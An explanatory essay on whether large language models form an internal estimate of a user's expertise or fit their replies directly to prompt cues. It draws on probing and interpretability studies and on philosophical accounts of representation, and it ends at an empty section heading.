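# Do language models infer a user's expertise, or only react to the words in the prompt?

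## The two accounts of how a reply comes to fit the user

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can reply differently depending on who is asking. A specialist may get a short technical answer, and a beginner a longer one that explains its terms. There are two competing explanations for this. On the inference account, the model forms an internal estimate of the user's expertise (how much the user knows about the subject), and many features of the reply depend on that estimate. On the correlation account, those features depend directly on cues in the prompt, with no estimate of the user in between. A cue is anything in the prompt that is statistically related to the user's expertise, such as a piece of jargon, a mistake or a stated job.

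### One question in two wordings

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database, and finding one customer's orders has become slow. The shop's database administrator types: "Lookups on the orders table by customer_id have degraded as the table has grown. What should I check first?" The shop's owner types: "Our database takes ages to find a customer's orders now that there are so many. What should I check first?" Both describe the same problem, and the same fix probably works for both, which is to add an index to the column of customer numbers. An index is a sorted list that lets the database jump to the right rows instead of reading all of them.

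A plausible reply to the administrator says to run EXPLAIN on the query, look for a full table scan, and add an index on customer_id without locking the table. A plausible reply to the owner compares the missing index to the one at the back of a book, gives a command, explains where to paste it, and advises making a backup first. The fault is the same, but the replies differ in vocabulary, length, definitions and warnings.

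This pair is invented, but *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar one from work on a company's software assistant. When the question is "What is a schema", a novice gets an easier answer with an example, and an expert gets a brief one full of jargon. That system told the model which kind of user it was answering. The dispute is about cases like the one in the shop, where nobody tells the model.

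### What the model has to go on

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word; "customer_id" would probably be split into several. The context window is the span of tokens the model can take into account at once. It holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any of the reply the model has already written.

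The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers for a token, drawing on those for earlier tokens, and the last layer yields the probabilities for the next token. The numbers calculated at each layer are called activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta that has 5,120 activations for each token at each layer.

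In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the settings that govern what the layers calculate. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using example dialogues and ratings of replies, until the model answers as an assistant. Either stage could teach a model to fit its replies to users. Pretraining text includes forums where specialists answer specialists as well as primers for beginners, and the people who rate replies may well prefer ones that suit the asker. But the weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so any estimate the model has of this particular shop owner must be in the activations or in words the model writes before it answers.

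In a typed conversation, the model has access to the user only through text. A stored profile is also text. Li and colleagues, for example, add the user's level to the prompt as instructions. *ExPerT* (2026) uses a person's typing rhythm as evidence of expertise, but the language model still receives a summary of the keystrokes in its prompt.

Inferring expertise is itself a way of conditioning on tokens, because the model can estimate expertise only from the tokens in its context window, and the estimate can affect the user only through the tokens the model then generates. The two accounts differ on whether the model forms such an estimate between reading the prompt and producing the reply.

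### The two causal diagrams

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the inference account. Its example is the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American user, for whom the answer is brown, while "colour" suggests a British user, for whom it is black and white. In the paper's causal diagram, arrows run from the text to both the question's meaning and the user's background, and from each of these to the reply.

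The same diagram describes the shop example if expertise replaces background. Arrows run from the words "lookups", "customer_id" and "degraded" to a single estimate of the user's expertise, and from that estimate to the reply's vocabulary, length, definitions and warnings. The content of the question has its own arrow to the reply, which is why both replies mention an index. This structure is called mediation because the cues affect the reply through an intermediate variable. In the pure form of the account, once the estimate and the content are fixed, changing the cues does not change the reply.

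In the correlation account, the model can fit its reply to the shop owner without representing how much the owner knows. A column name in the prompt makes column names more likely in the reply, a chatty sentence makes chatty sentences more likely, and a complaint without technical detail makes step-by-step instructions more likely, because such texts appeared together in the training data.

With four cues and five features of the reply, the first diagram needs nine arrows and the second as many as twenty. More importantly, if one estimate drives all five features, changing the estimate should change all five together, including features with no obvious tie to the cue that changed it. A passing mention of a "B-tree" (a common type of index) might then lead the model to leave out the advice to make a backup. On the correlation account, this would happen only if training had linked that term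 specifically with leaving out that advice.

People who write about B-trees presumably don't often remind their readers to make backups, so the model may have left out the reminder because of that correlation, without inferring anything about the user. A difference between two replies therefore rarely shows which account is right. The football example has the same weakness. American spelling and brown footballs occur together in American texts, so "color" could make "brown" more likely in the same way. In the diagram that Jin and colleagues use, text affects the reply only through meaning or background, so any difference that remains when meaning is held constant counts as an effect of background. On the correlation account, text can also affect the reply directly. Jin and colleagues would have preferred to set the background variable itself, but they judged that finding it inside a model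 was beyond the interpretability research of the time, so they varied the text instead.

Real models may well fall between the two diagrams. An estimate of the user's expertise could determine which definitions and warnings the reply includes, while the vocabulary only matches the prompt's. The model could also form several narrow estimates, such as that the user knows SQL but has never restored a backup, without forming a general one. Or the activations could contain information about the user's expertise that has no influence on the reply. An outside classifier could then identify the user's level from the activations, even though the correlation account would still correctly explain how the model produced the reply.

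Both accounts often apply to systems designed to estimate expertise as well. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes an assistant that questions the user, estimates a level from the answers and passes that level to the step that writes the final answer. That step also receives the conversation history, so the user's wording can still influence the answer directly.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how five models respond to demographic cues, not cues to expertise, and found a pattern that neither diagram fully predicts. An internal signal tracked the changes in the models' recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. When several cues appeared together, their internal signals largely combined, but the changes in output did not simply add up. The combined signals look like the result of cues feeding a shared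 estimate. The changes in output are harder to interpret. They could fail to add up because there is a second route to the output, or because a reply can only change so much. For example, a reply that already defines every term has no room for more definitions.

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people. *Stick or Switch* contrasts theories on which speakers keep an updated model of the person they are addressing with "minimalist" theories, on which their wording depends mostly on low-level cues and priming (the tendency to reuse words one has just heard). In *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions*, Horton and Brennan (2016) argue that priming alone is not enough, using conversations in which pairs of people matched cards showing abstract figures. One pair had settled on "the bell bottomed jumper" for a figure. When one of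 them moved to a new partner, she described it as "looks like maybe a person jumping in the air who is wearing bell bottoms", and when she rejoined her old partner, she returned to a short label at once. Priming by the most recently used phrase does not explain why her wording changed with the listener. She could have managed this by remembering a single fact, such as whether she had discussed this figure with this person before, and Horton and Brennan do not conclude that she kept a detailed model of her partner's mind. If a language model does form an estimate of the user, it could be equally crude.

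### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a chatbot "knows" it is talking to a beginner may mean any of these:

1. The replies vary with the cues.
2. The model can name the user's level when someone asks it to.
3. An internal estimate of the user's level drives ordinary replies, when nobody has asked for one.
4. The model senses the user's level in the way a person would.

Both accounts predict that replies vary with cues. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) examines this kind of variation, looking at how a user's education and command of English affect what a model does. Replies can also vary without fitting the user well. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo label 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations for the expertise visible in the user's messages and, separately, for the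 expertise the replies seemed to assume. The replies assumed more than the user had shown in 57.4% of conversations and less in 4.23%. The labels come from a model, though people checked a sample, and the study is correlational. Still, if the assistant closely tracked each user's level, the result would not be so lopsided unless it deliberately aimed high.

Stating a user's level when asked is a different task from adapting a reply to it, and models may do it poorly. Li and colleagues had a model rate 1,198 real queries on a scale of 0 for novice, 1 for intermediate and 2 for expert. Queries from intermediate users averaged 0.431 and those from experts 0.528, so the average expert query was rated about halfway between novice and intermediate. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell a user's level of education unless the chat stated it. Even accurate ratings would not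 show that a model estimates the user's level when it answers an ordinary question. A model could also base its replies on an estimate that it cannot report.

The inference account holds that an internal estimate of the user drives ordinary replies. Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs and aims of any text's author, and that these representations then affect what the model writes. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots, using "user model" to mean a set of internal estimates about the user. They look for estimates of age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not expertise. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that user models are internal states researchers can both read and overwrite, but its main result concerns the user's apparent intent and whether the model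 refuses a request. Applying this work to the shop owner's knowledge of databases is therefore an extrapolation.

Comparing models with people is a stronger claim still, and Andreas explicitly says that neither part of his own claim implies that models are human-like in general. The comparison also somewhat overrates people, who to a fair extent react to the words when they judge someone outside their own field. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, showed participants two strangers' descriptions of the same pictures and asked which stranger would do better on a quiz about the topic. With one description from each stranger, participants chose correctly 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With twelve, they reached 74%, close to a practical ceiling of about 79%. But participants who knew little about the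 topic gave credit for specific statements whether they were true or false, and only the more knowledgeable participants marked the strangers down for errors.

In *What's in a Name?*, participants who knew the names of certain objects noticed which names a partner used, revised their beliefs about the partner's knowledge more accurately as a result, and adjusted their own wording to match. The study had only two such participants. A model could in principle do the same, if "sensing" expertise means only this kind of updating. But if it means being aware of judging someone, it is hard to see how a study of replies or activations could establish it.

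### Expertise and its look-alikes

Several other properties of a user or a prompt can produce the same difference in replies. Researchers most easily confuse expertise with education, but the shop's owner may be a retired law professor and the administrator may have left school at sixteen. Expertise is also narrower than education. Li and colleagues note that a user of the software they studied can easily be an expert in one part of it and a novice in another.

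Fluency is also distinct from expertise. An administrator writing in a second language might type "search by customer_id very slow, index exist, why planner not use". The grammar is poor, but the question shows more knowledge of databases than the owner's well-formed sentence.

Register, meaning how formal and technical a text is regardless of who wrote it, is a bigger problem because it overlaps with the cues themselves. An owner who pastes in an error message has written a highly technical prompt without understanding the message. Experts can also write differently from how people expect. In Li and colleagues' data, experts used more jargon and longer sentences than intermediate users (11.0 words against 9.66), yet their queries were easier to read, scoring 86.0 against 79.3 on a standard readability scale. Bower and colleagues found no clear sign that knowledgeable people wrote longer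 descriptions, but people who scored above 90% on the quiz made about three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50%.

Some definitions of expertise include how the user writes. In *ExPerT*, the novice has little or no prior knowledge and may ask vague or unfocused questions, while the expert has deep knowledge and is fluent in the language of the field. A label defined partly by wording can be predicted from wording, so a study that uses one may measure style instead of knowledge. *Clarify User Expertise* stays closer to knowledge by giving each simulated user a list of concepts they know and a list of concepts they do not.

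The question itself can also explain why a reply fits the user. Palta and colleagues found more high-level users and more high-level replies in technical subjects such as programming than in subjects such as entertainment. User level and reply level would therefore correlate across a large set of conversations even if the assistant treated everyone who asked about programming alike. The difficulty of a question can have the same effect within a single subject. If an administrator asks what an index is because she is writing a handout for new staff, she has asked an easy question, and a plain answer suits it regardless of what, if anything, the model has inferred about her.

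## What "just predicting tokens" settles and leaves open

The standard description of a large language model is a machine that predicts the next token. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines it this way. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts the description but considers it a misconception to treat it as a complete account. A common objection to the inference account is that a model that only predicts the next token can't be working out how much a user knows. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what good prediction requires and whether a model could achieve it in more than one way.

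### What training rewards

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over the training text, which is called the cross-entropy loss. Nothing in this loss refers to the writer, the reader or what either of them knows, so expertise matters to pretraining only so far as it makes the next token easier to predict.

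*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if some program could tell a model's passages from real ones, the model's next-token loss could be lower than it is. Such a program could easily detect an answer that starts at a specialist's level and halfway through begins explaining what a table is, if real answers rarely do that. Training on single tokens therefore also pushes a model towards answers that stay at one level. This result is about the text a model produces and leaves open how the model produces it.

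After post-training, a model's probabilities no longer simply estimate how existing text would continue. Lin points out that training on example dialogues (instruction tuning) and on people's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the result is not the original predictor with a filter on top.

Authors disagree about how much post-training matters. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers the change modest, since the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, slightly skewed towards words that users and raters would approve of. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, think post-training gives the model a new function. Play-Doh, they note, began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy when its makers redesigned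 it after children started playing with it. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it remains a water displacer because its makers apparently never reworked it for that purpose. The three authors think post-training makes language models more like Play-Doh, because developers optimize them for answering questions.

Even if that is right, we can't infer from a new function which mechanism carries it out. An internal estimate of expertise would become more useful to the model if raters preferred replies that suit the asker, but it wouldn't help the model decide whether to include definitions if raters preferred them in every reply.

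### A sum over levels of expertise

There is a good argument that estimating the asker's expertise would help a model predict. Let *e* stand for the asker's level, and suppose for simplicity that there are only two levels, expert and novice. The probability that the asker is an expert and the next token is a certain word equals the probability that the asker is an expert, given the context, times the probability of the word given both. Adding the same product for novices gives the total probability of the word:

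p(next | context) = Σₑ p(next | e, context) × p(e | context)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σₑ means "add up over the levels". *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes this sum for latents in general, which are variables that affect the text without appearing in it. It labels the first factor "Condition on the latent" and the second "Infer latent". By Bayes' rule, the probability of each level in the second factor is proportional to how common that level is times how likely people at that level are to write such a prompt.

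The formula applies to each token of a reply in turn, and multiplying the results gives the probability of the whole reply. The thing to predict can therefore be a larger event, such as "a reply without definitions".

Suppose 1,000 people ask about a slow database, and 300 of them are experts. The term "B-tree" is used by 40% of the experts and 5% of the novices, or 120 experts and 35 novices. Someone who uses the term is therefore an expert with probability 120/155, or 0.77, up from 0.3. Now suppose 80% of experts and 10% of novices get a reply without definitions, whether or not they used the term. Someone who used it gets such a reply with probability 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.23, or 0.64. For someone who didn't, the probability of being an expert falls to 0.21, and the probability of getting a reply without definitions is 0.25.

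A predictor that ignored the term would predict 0.31 for everyone, and its average penalty on this prediction would be 0.62. Taking the term into account lowers the penalty to 0.58. The gain is small, but pretraining text contains an enormous number of similar opportunities.

Once the model starts writing, its own words join the context, so the formula counts them as evidence about the user too. If the model happens to include a definition for someone who used the term, the probability that this person is an expert drops from 0.77 to 0.43, though the person has done nothing new. That inference is reasonable in a forum thread, where a human who stops to define a word has probably formed a view of the asker, but a chatbot may include the definition only because of a random draw. Andreas similarly argues that a model begins without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and that each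 token it samples adds information about who is supposed to be speaking.

### The same output from a stored link

A model could arrive at 0.64 without calculating 0.77, by storing 0.64 for prompts that contain the term and 0.25 for prompts that don't. It would make the same predictions for all 1,000 people as a model that does calculate 0.77, and would have the same penalty of 0.58. Training can't favour either model on the basis of this loss, and nobody could tell them apart from their replies to these prompts. So the formula shows that estimating the asker's level is useful for prediction, but not that any model does it.

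The formula holds whatever *e* stands for. If *e* were the asker's star sign, the sum would return the number it started with, since star signs presumably have no bearing on databases. Register is a more troublesome substitute, because replacing experts and novices with "technical threads" and "plain threads" and keeping the same numbers again gives 0.64. A model that worked this way would be inferring a hidden property of the text rather than of the asker, and it would go wrong with the shop owner who pastes in an error message. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* lists attributes of style among the latents that a model might infer.

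Storing an answer for every prompt soon becomes impractical. Twenty terms that may each be present or absent make 1,048,576 combinations, and the training text will lack most of them, so a model that handles new combinations must have learned something more general. That could be an estimate of the user's expertise, but the model could also add up the contributions of the twenty terms separately for each feature of the reply. This second method needs more connections than one shared estimate would, but the loss as stated doesn't penalize extra connections, and these models have billions of weights. The fact that a shared estimate is simpler therefore doesn't show that models use one, though tests that combine cues can help determine whether they do.

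### Small models that infer a hidden source

Small models trained on data from a known source give the inference account better support. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and the text never states that author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network than the transformers behind today's chatbots, and it carries an internal state from token to token.

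A linear classifier identified the author's type from that state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy on articles it hadn't seen. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for articles by A-type authors, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network therefore had an internal state that tracked a hidden fact about the author, and changing that state changed what it wrote. This is a very small-scale example of what the inference account describes. The setting makes this easy because there are only three types and the author's type determines which statements can follow.

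Andreas also describes an experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues, who trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The value of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that neuron at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. However, a text's wording reveals sentiment much more directly than it reveals expertise.

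Another of Andreas's examples is closer to expertise. He gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to fall first, and added that this was incorrect. In its output, the model kept Pat's knowledge separate from the facts of physics. But the prompt stated Pat's background, and the word "physicist" could make a correct prediction more likely even if the model had no representation of Pat.

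*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical account of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". In this theory, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, which determines how likely each token is to follow another. The model has to infer the concept to continue the document, and in-context learning applies the same ability to a prompt.

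The proof divides the prompt's probability under each rival concept by its probability under the right one. If the concepts differ enough, the average log ratio per example approaches a negative number *r*. The rival's weight after *n* examples then shrinks roughly as exp(*nr*), toward zero. Cues to expertise could accumulate similarly. In the database example, if askers at each level of expertise used a second term at the same rate as the first, and independently of it, adding that term to the prompt would raise the probability that the asker is an expert from 0.77 to 0.96.

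But Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly, so their theorem describes a perfect predictor's output, whatever computation produces it. They also trained transformers and LSTMs on a small artificial dataset. Both learned in context, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the data. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The theory doesn't explain this difference, which also makes it harder to infer how a model works from its training objective.

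In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the estimates inside transformers. They started with hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit tokens as they go. A belief state is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the unseen states after reading the tokens so far.

One of their simple examples is a sequence that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who comes in partway and reads "01" knows that the random digit is next and that 0 must follow it. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is 1 three times out of four. An observer who kept only the odds for the next digit could not tell these two cases apart. Replies can have the same structure. A reply to the database administrator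 and a reply to the shop owner might both open with "Add an index" and differ only after that.

The main test of this idea used a process with 36 belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next token. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the belief states, then measured the distances between the mapped points. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but not those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The match appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers. In a simpler process with three hidden states, the final layer was enough. The pattern in that process vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

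This is direct evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce internal estimates of something hidden, and that these estimates can contain more information than the probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues suggest that different users are separate components of the process that generates real text, so that a model must infer from context which user it is dealing with. They expect the theory to predict how quickly models adapt to users, but they didn't test this.

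These experiments used much simpler data than a chatbot is trained on. The processes had three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. Belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than the model has activations, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the networks use the estimates to update their beliefs. They mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the 36-state process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so even perfect prediction doesn't require a model to arrange its estimates in the way these experiments found.

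### Objections about meaning and knowledge

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) extends the criticism to readers, saying that a model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind", since a model learns from text without ever having to communicate ideas to a listener (quoted in Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025, *Deflating Deflationism*). If a model of the reader's state of mind includes an estimate of what the reader knows, this claim contradicts the view that language models infer a user's expertise. Underwood (2021), in *latent spaces of culture*, objected to the claim that models have no access to meaning, but agreed that they did not yet represent an interlocutor's state of mind.

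The argument about form may be right about meaning, but it doesn't rule out an estimate of expertise. Andreas's network received only strings of symbols, and no one would say it understood them, but its internal state still tracked the type of author. The point about listeners is also weaker than it looks. The model didn't share thoughts with a listener during pretraining, but the people who wrote the text did, and they adjusted their writing to the people they were answering. For example, forum replies may define "index" for one asker but not for another, and a model can learn from that difference.

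The phrase "stochastic parrot" adds a claim about how models work. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the original definition, that a language model is "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, and responds that current models are surely more than that. Shanahan, though he criticizes loose talk about language models, also denies that cutting and pasting could explain how they solve reasoning problems they haven't seen. But the correlation account doesn't require cutting and pasting, because it also allows flexible, general rules that don't use an estimate of the user.

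Shanahan's own objection is to the word "know". Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob is aware that Alice is asking, and his familiarity with her interests and background knowledge shapes his reply. She gets the same answer, Burundi, from BOT, an imaginary chatbot built on a language model. Shanahan argues that BOT doesn't know its questions come from a person, and by implication "knows nothing about that person". He argues that belief in the full sense requires being able to check one's words against a shared world. He considers whether training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description, but says they could not be sensitive to whether a statement is true.

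That does complicate estimates of expertise, which should fall when a user gets something wrong. Without other sources, a model can compare the user's statement only with what other texts tend to say, so it might mistake a popular misconception for knowledge. Bower and colleagues found the same weakness in people who judge someone outside their own field. The model's estimate would be unreliable in places, but it could still shape the reply.

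In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he never meant to defend the reductionist reading of his earlier paper. He explains that he meant nothing metaphysical by "just" and "really", and that he should have written that tasks are "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. He finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", as long as nobody takes "knows" in its full sense. He objects to careless wording, and that objection doesn't settle whether something inside the model tracks the colleague's background.

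Both vocabularies can also describe the same behaviour. In one of Shanahan's examples, a prompt pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", then gives "crick, crack". The likely continuation is "cruck". Shanahan calls this pattern completion, while Xie and colleagues would call it inferring the concept that the examples share. Both descriptions fit the answer "cruck", so it can't show which is better.

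### Levels of explanation

Grzankowski and colleagues question the opening objection's assumption that token prediction and inference are rival explanations. They argue that one explanation makes another superfluous only if the two compete and the first is better. People generally accept that an action can have both a neurological and a psychological explanation. Similarly, "it's just predicting the next token" may be true of a reply that also depends on an estimate of the user. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why the two levels of explanation conflict in a language model but not in a person.

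Next-token prediction is also a very general description that covers many narrower tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that continuing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic. Similarly, continuing a thread in which a patient expert answers a confused beginner is partly the task of answering a beginner. The general description doesn't imply that a model can't learn the narrower task.

The phrase also does badly on the second condition, because it fits any output and so can't predict which one a model will give. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice on baking. Both predict tokens, and that doesn't explain why the first is good at questions about pitchers and poor at questions about eggs. Lin gives the real example of GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models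 without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. All of these models predict tokens, so that doesn't explain the difference in their scores. Likewise, the phrase would fit a chatbot that adapts to beginners just as well as one that treats everybody alike.

However, this defence protects the inference account only from the objection that models are "just predicting tokens". For any given feature of the reply, the correlation account denies that an estimate of the user is involved, so it competes with the inference account rather than describing the same process at a lower level. Rejecting "just" doesn't favour either account. A defender of the correlation account could readily accept Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's own proposal that models learn networks of association among tokens as well as predicting them.

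Simplicity doesn't settle the question either. Grzankowski and colleagues note that parsimony decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equal. For one cue and one feature of the reply, the correlation account is simpler because it doesn't need an estimate of the user's expertise. With many cues and many features, a shared estimate needs fewer links between them. Experiments are needed to find out how many features change together, and therefore which account is simpler.

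### What the phrase rules out

Taken literally, "just predicting tokens" means that a model cannot detect a user's hesitation or confusion unless it left a trace in the context, and that pretraining includes no separate task of assessing people. If a pretrained model does estimate expertise, the estimate is a by-product of predicting text, although post-training may have strengthened it.

The replies in the training text depended on how much the answerer thought the asker knew, which isn't always how much the asker did know. An internal estimate learned from those replies would therefore be an estimate of how expert the user would seem to the answerers. If forum regulars tend to talk down to people who write in a second language, a model predicts their replies better by doing the same. The administrator who writes "index exist, why planner not use" could then get a beginner's answer even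 from a model that has an internal estimate and uses it as it was trained to.

People who say a chatbot "knows" it is talking to a beginner may mean any of four things. The first is that its replies vary with cues about the user's level, which we should expect from a model that just predicts tokens, because the cues help prediction. The second is that the model can name the user's level on request, and the third is that an internal estimate of that level drives its ordinary replies. Knowing that the model predicts tokens doesn't settle either claim. The fourth is that the model senses the user's level as a person would. A token predictor lacks a person's eyes and ears, but questions about experience need separate arguments.

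"Just predicting tokens" also can't support the correlation account, though people often use it that way. The correlation account says the reply is only statistically tied to the wording. This is a claim about mechanism, so it needs evidence about mechanism as much as the inference account does. The phrase doesn't provide that evidence, because it applies equally to the model that works out 0.77 on the way to 0.64 and the model that has 0.64 stored.

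## What it takes to represent a user's expertise

Researchers need to define an internal estimate before they can test whether a chatbot estimates how much its user knows. In machine learning, "representation" often means any set of activations, and in that sense every model represents everything in its prompt. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly. They have no agreed theory, but Shea finds that many of their theories share the idea that something inside a system correlates with or corresponds to something in the world, and that the system uses this relation to perform a task.

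Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar ideas into three criteria that experiments on language models can test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding describes these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than strict necessary and sufficient conditions, and treats the evidence for each as a matter of degree.

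Her own examples are mostly grammatical, such as whether BERT, an older language model from Google, mistakes "waltzes" for a verb in "John danced waltzes across the room". A word's part of speech is a property of the text, whereas expertise belongs to a person, and the model has access only to text. The criteria therefore need some care when applied to expertise.

### Carrying information

A state carries information about a property if learning the state reduces uncertainty about the property. Of the 1,000 people who asked about a slow database, 300 were experts. If that is all we know, our uncertainty about whether a given person is an expert is 0.88 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Learning whether the person used the term "B-tree" lowers this to 0.75 bits on average, so the term's presence or absence carries 0.13 bits of information about expertise.

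Researchers look for such information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Harding counts her first criterion as met if a probe predicts the property well enough on inputs it wasn't trained on.

This is a low bar, because the term "B-tree" carried its 0.13 bits before any model read it. The model calculates its activations from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about the user than the prompt does, and they don't contain much less. Harding notes that activations are nearly lossless encodings of the input, which means that a powerful enough probe may learn to work out the property for itself. Carrying information about the administrator's expertise is therefore not enough to show that the model has estimated it, since a sheet of paper with her question on it carries that information too.

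Some philosophers accept a low standard for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a long tradition that explains representation in terms of information, as when smoke carries information about fire or a thermometer about temperature. The paper argues that if mental representation consists in carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. That is a fair answer to people who think such models couldn't represent anything even in principle. It doesn't help to choose between the two accounts of how replies come to fit users, because the correlation account also allows activations to carry information about expertise.

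*Use and usability* (2026) argues that information in one brain area plays no role in producing or explaining behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system, even if its format would be convenient for a hypothetical decoder.

### Using the information

Harding's test for whether a model uses information about a property is to reduce that information in the activations, leave everything else in them unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about singular and plural makes both equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it still has the information that the subject is singular, and the intervention has disturbed something else.

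In the earlier figures, 80% of experts and 10% of novices get a reply without definitions. If a model produces this pattern by estimating expertise, removing the estimate should bring the two rates closer together, perhaps towards the 31% rate for all askers. The replies should still recommend an index. If they turn into nonsense or change the subject, the intervention has damaged the model's ability to understand the question, and the change in definitions is very weak evidence that the model was estimating expertise.

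It is hard to change only a model's representation of the user's expertise. The same activations also carry information about the subject, register and difficulty of the question, so an intervention on one property can easily change others. In one of the models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, edits aimed at one trait of the user flipped the model's answers about that trait 78% of the time, but also flipped its answers about the other twelve traits 37% of the time on average.

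### Being wrong about the user

Suppose the database administrator types on her phone, "The customer page is slow again, what do I do?" The model compares a database index to the one at the back of a book and explains where to paste a command. It may have treated her as a beginner because it misjudged her expertise. It may also have no estimate of her expertise, and her plain wording made a plain reply more likely.

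*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a usage that distinguishes representations, which can be false, from information, which is always true because it is whatever we can learn from a thing's causal history. If a model has no estimate of the user's expertise, its activations accurately reflect a plainly worded message, and there is no mistake inside the model even if the reply is annoying.

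To tell the cases apart, Harding would change only the candidate state, setting it to the correct value, "expert", and see whether the reply improves. If the analogy and the pasting instructions both disappear and the advice still fits the problem, a mistaken estimate of the user's expertise probably caused the analogy and the instructions.

Whether correcting a low estimate of the administrator's expertise is an improvement depends on the task, though. In pretraining, the model predicts replies from people who would probably have taken her for a beginner too, so the correction makes its predictions worse, but it makes the reply better if the task is to help her. Theories of representation also differ on whether a state misrepresents something when the system worked normally but the evidence was misleading, which is roughly what happened here.

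*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so criteria for diagnosing representation don't need to include the possibility of error. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider the criterion redundant for their purposes, because a state that represents whether a claim is true could assign the claim the wrong value. The criterion is still worth keeping for expertise, even if it is redundant in theory, because errors help to show whether a state is an estimate of the user's expertise or a record of her wording. The administrator's message would make an estimate of her expertise wrong but leave a record of her wording correct.

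### Which property the state stands for

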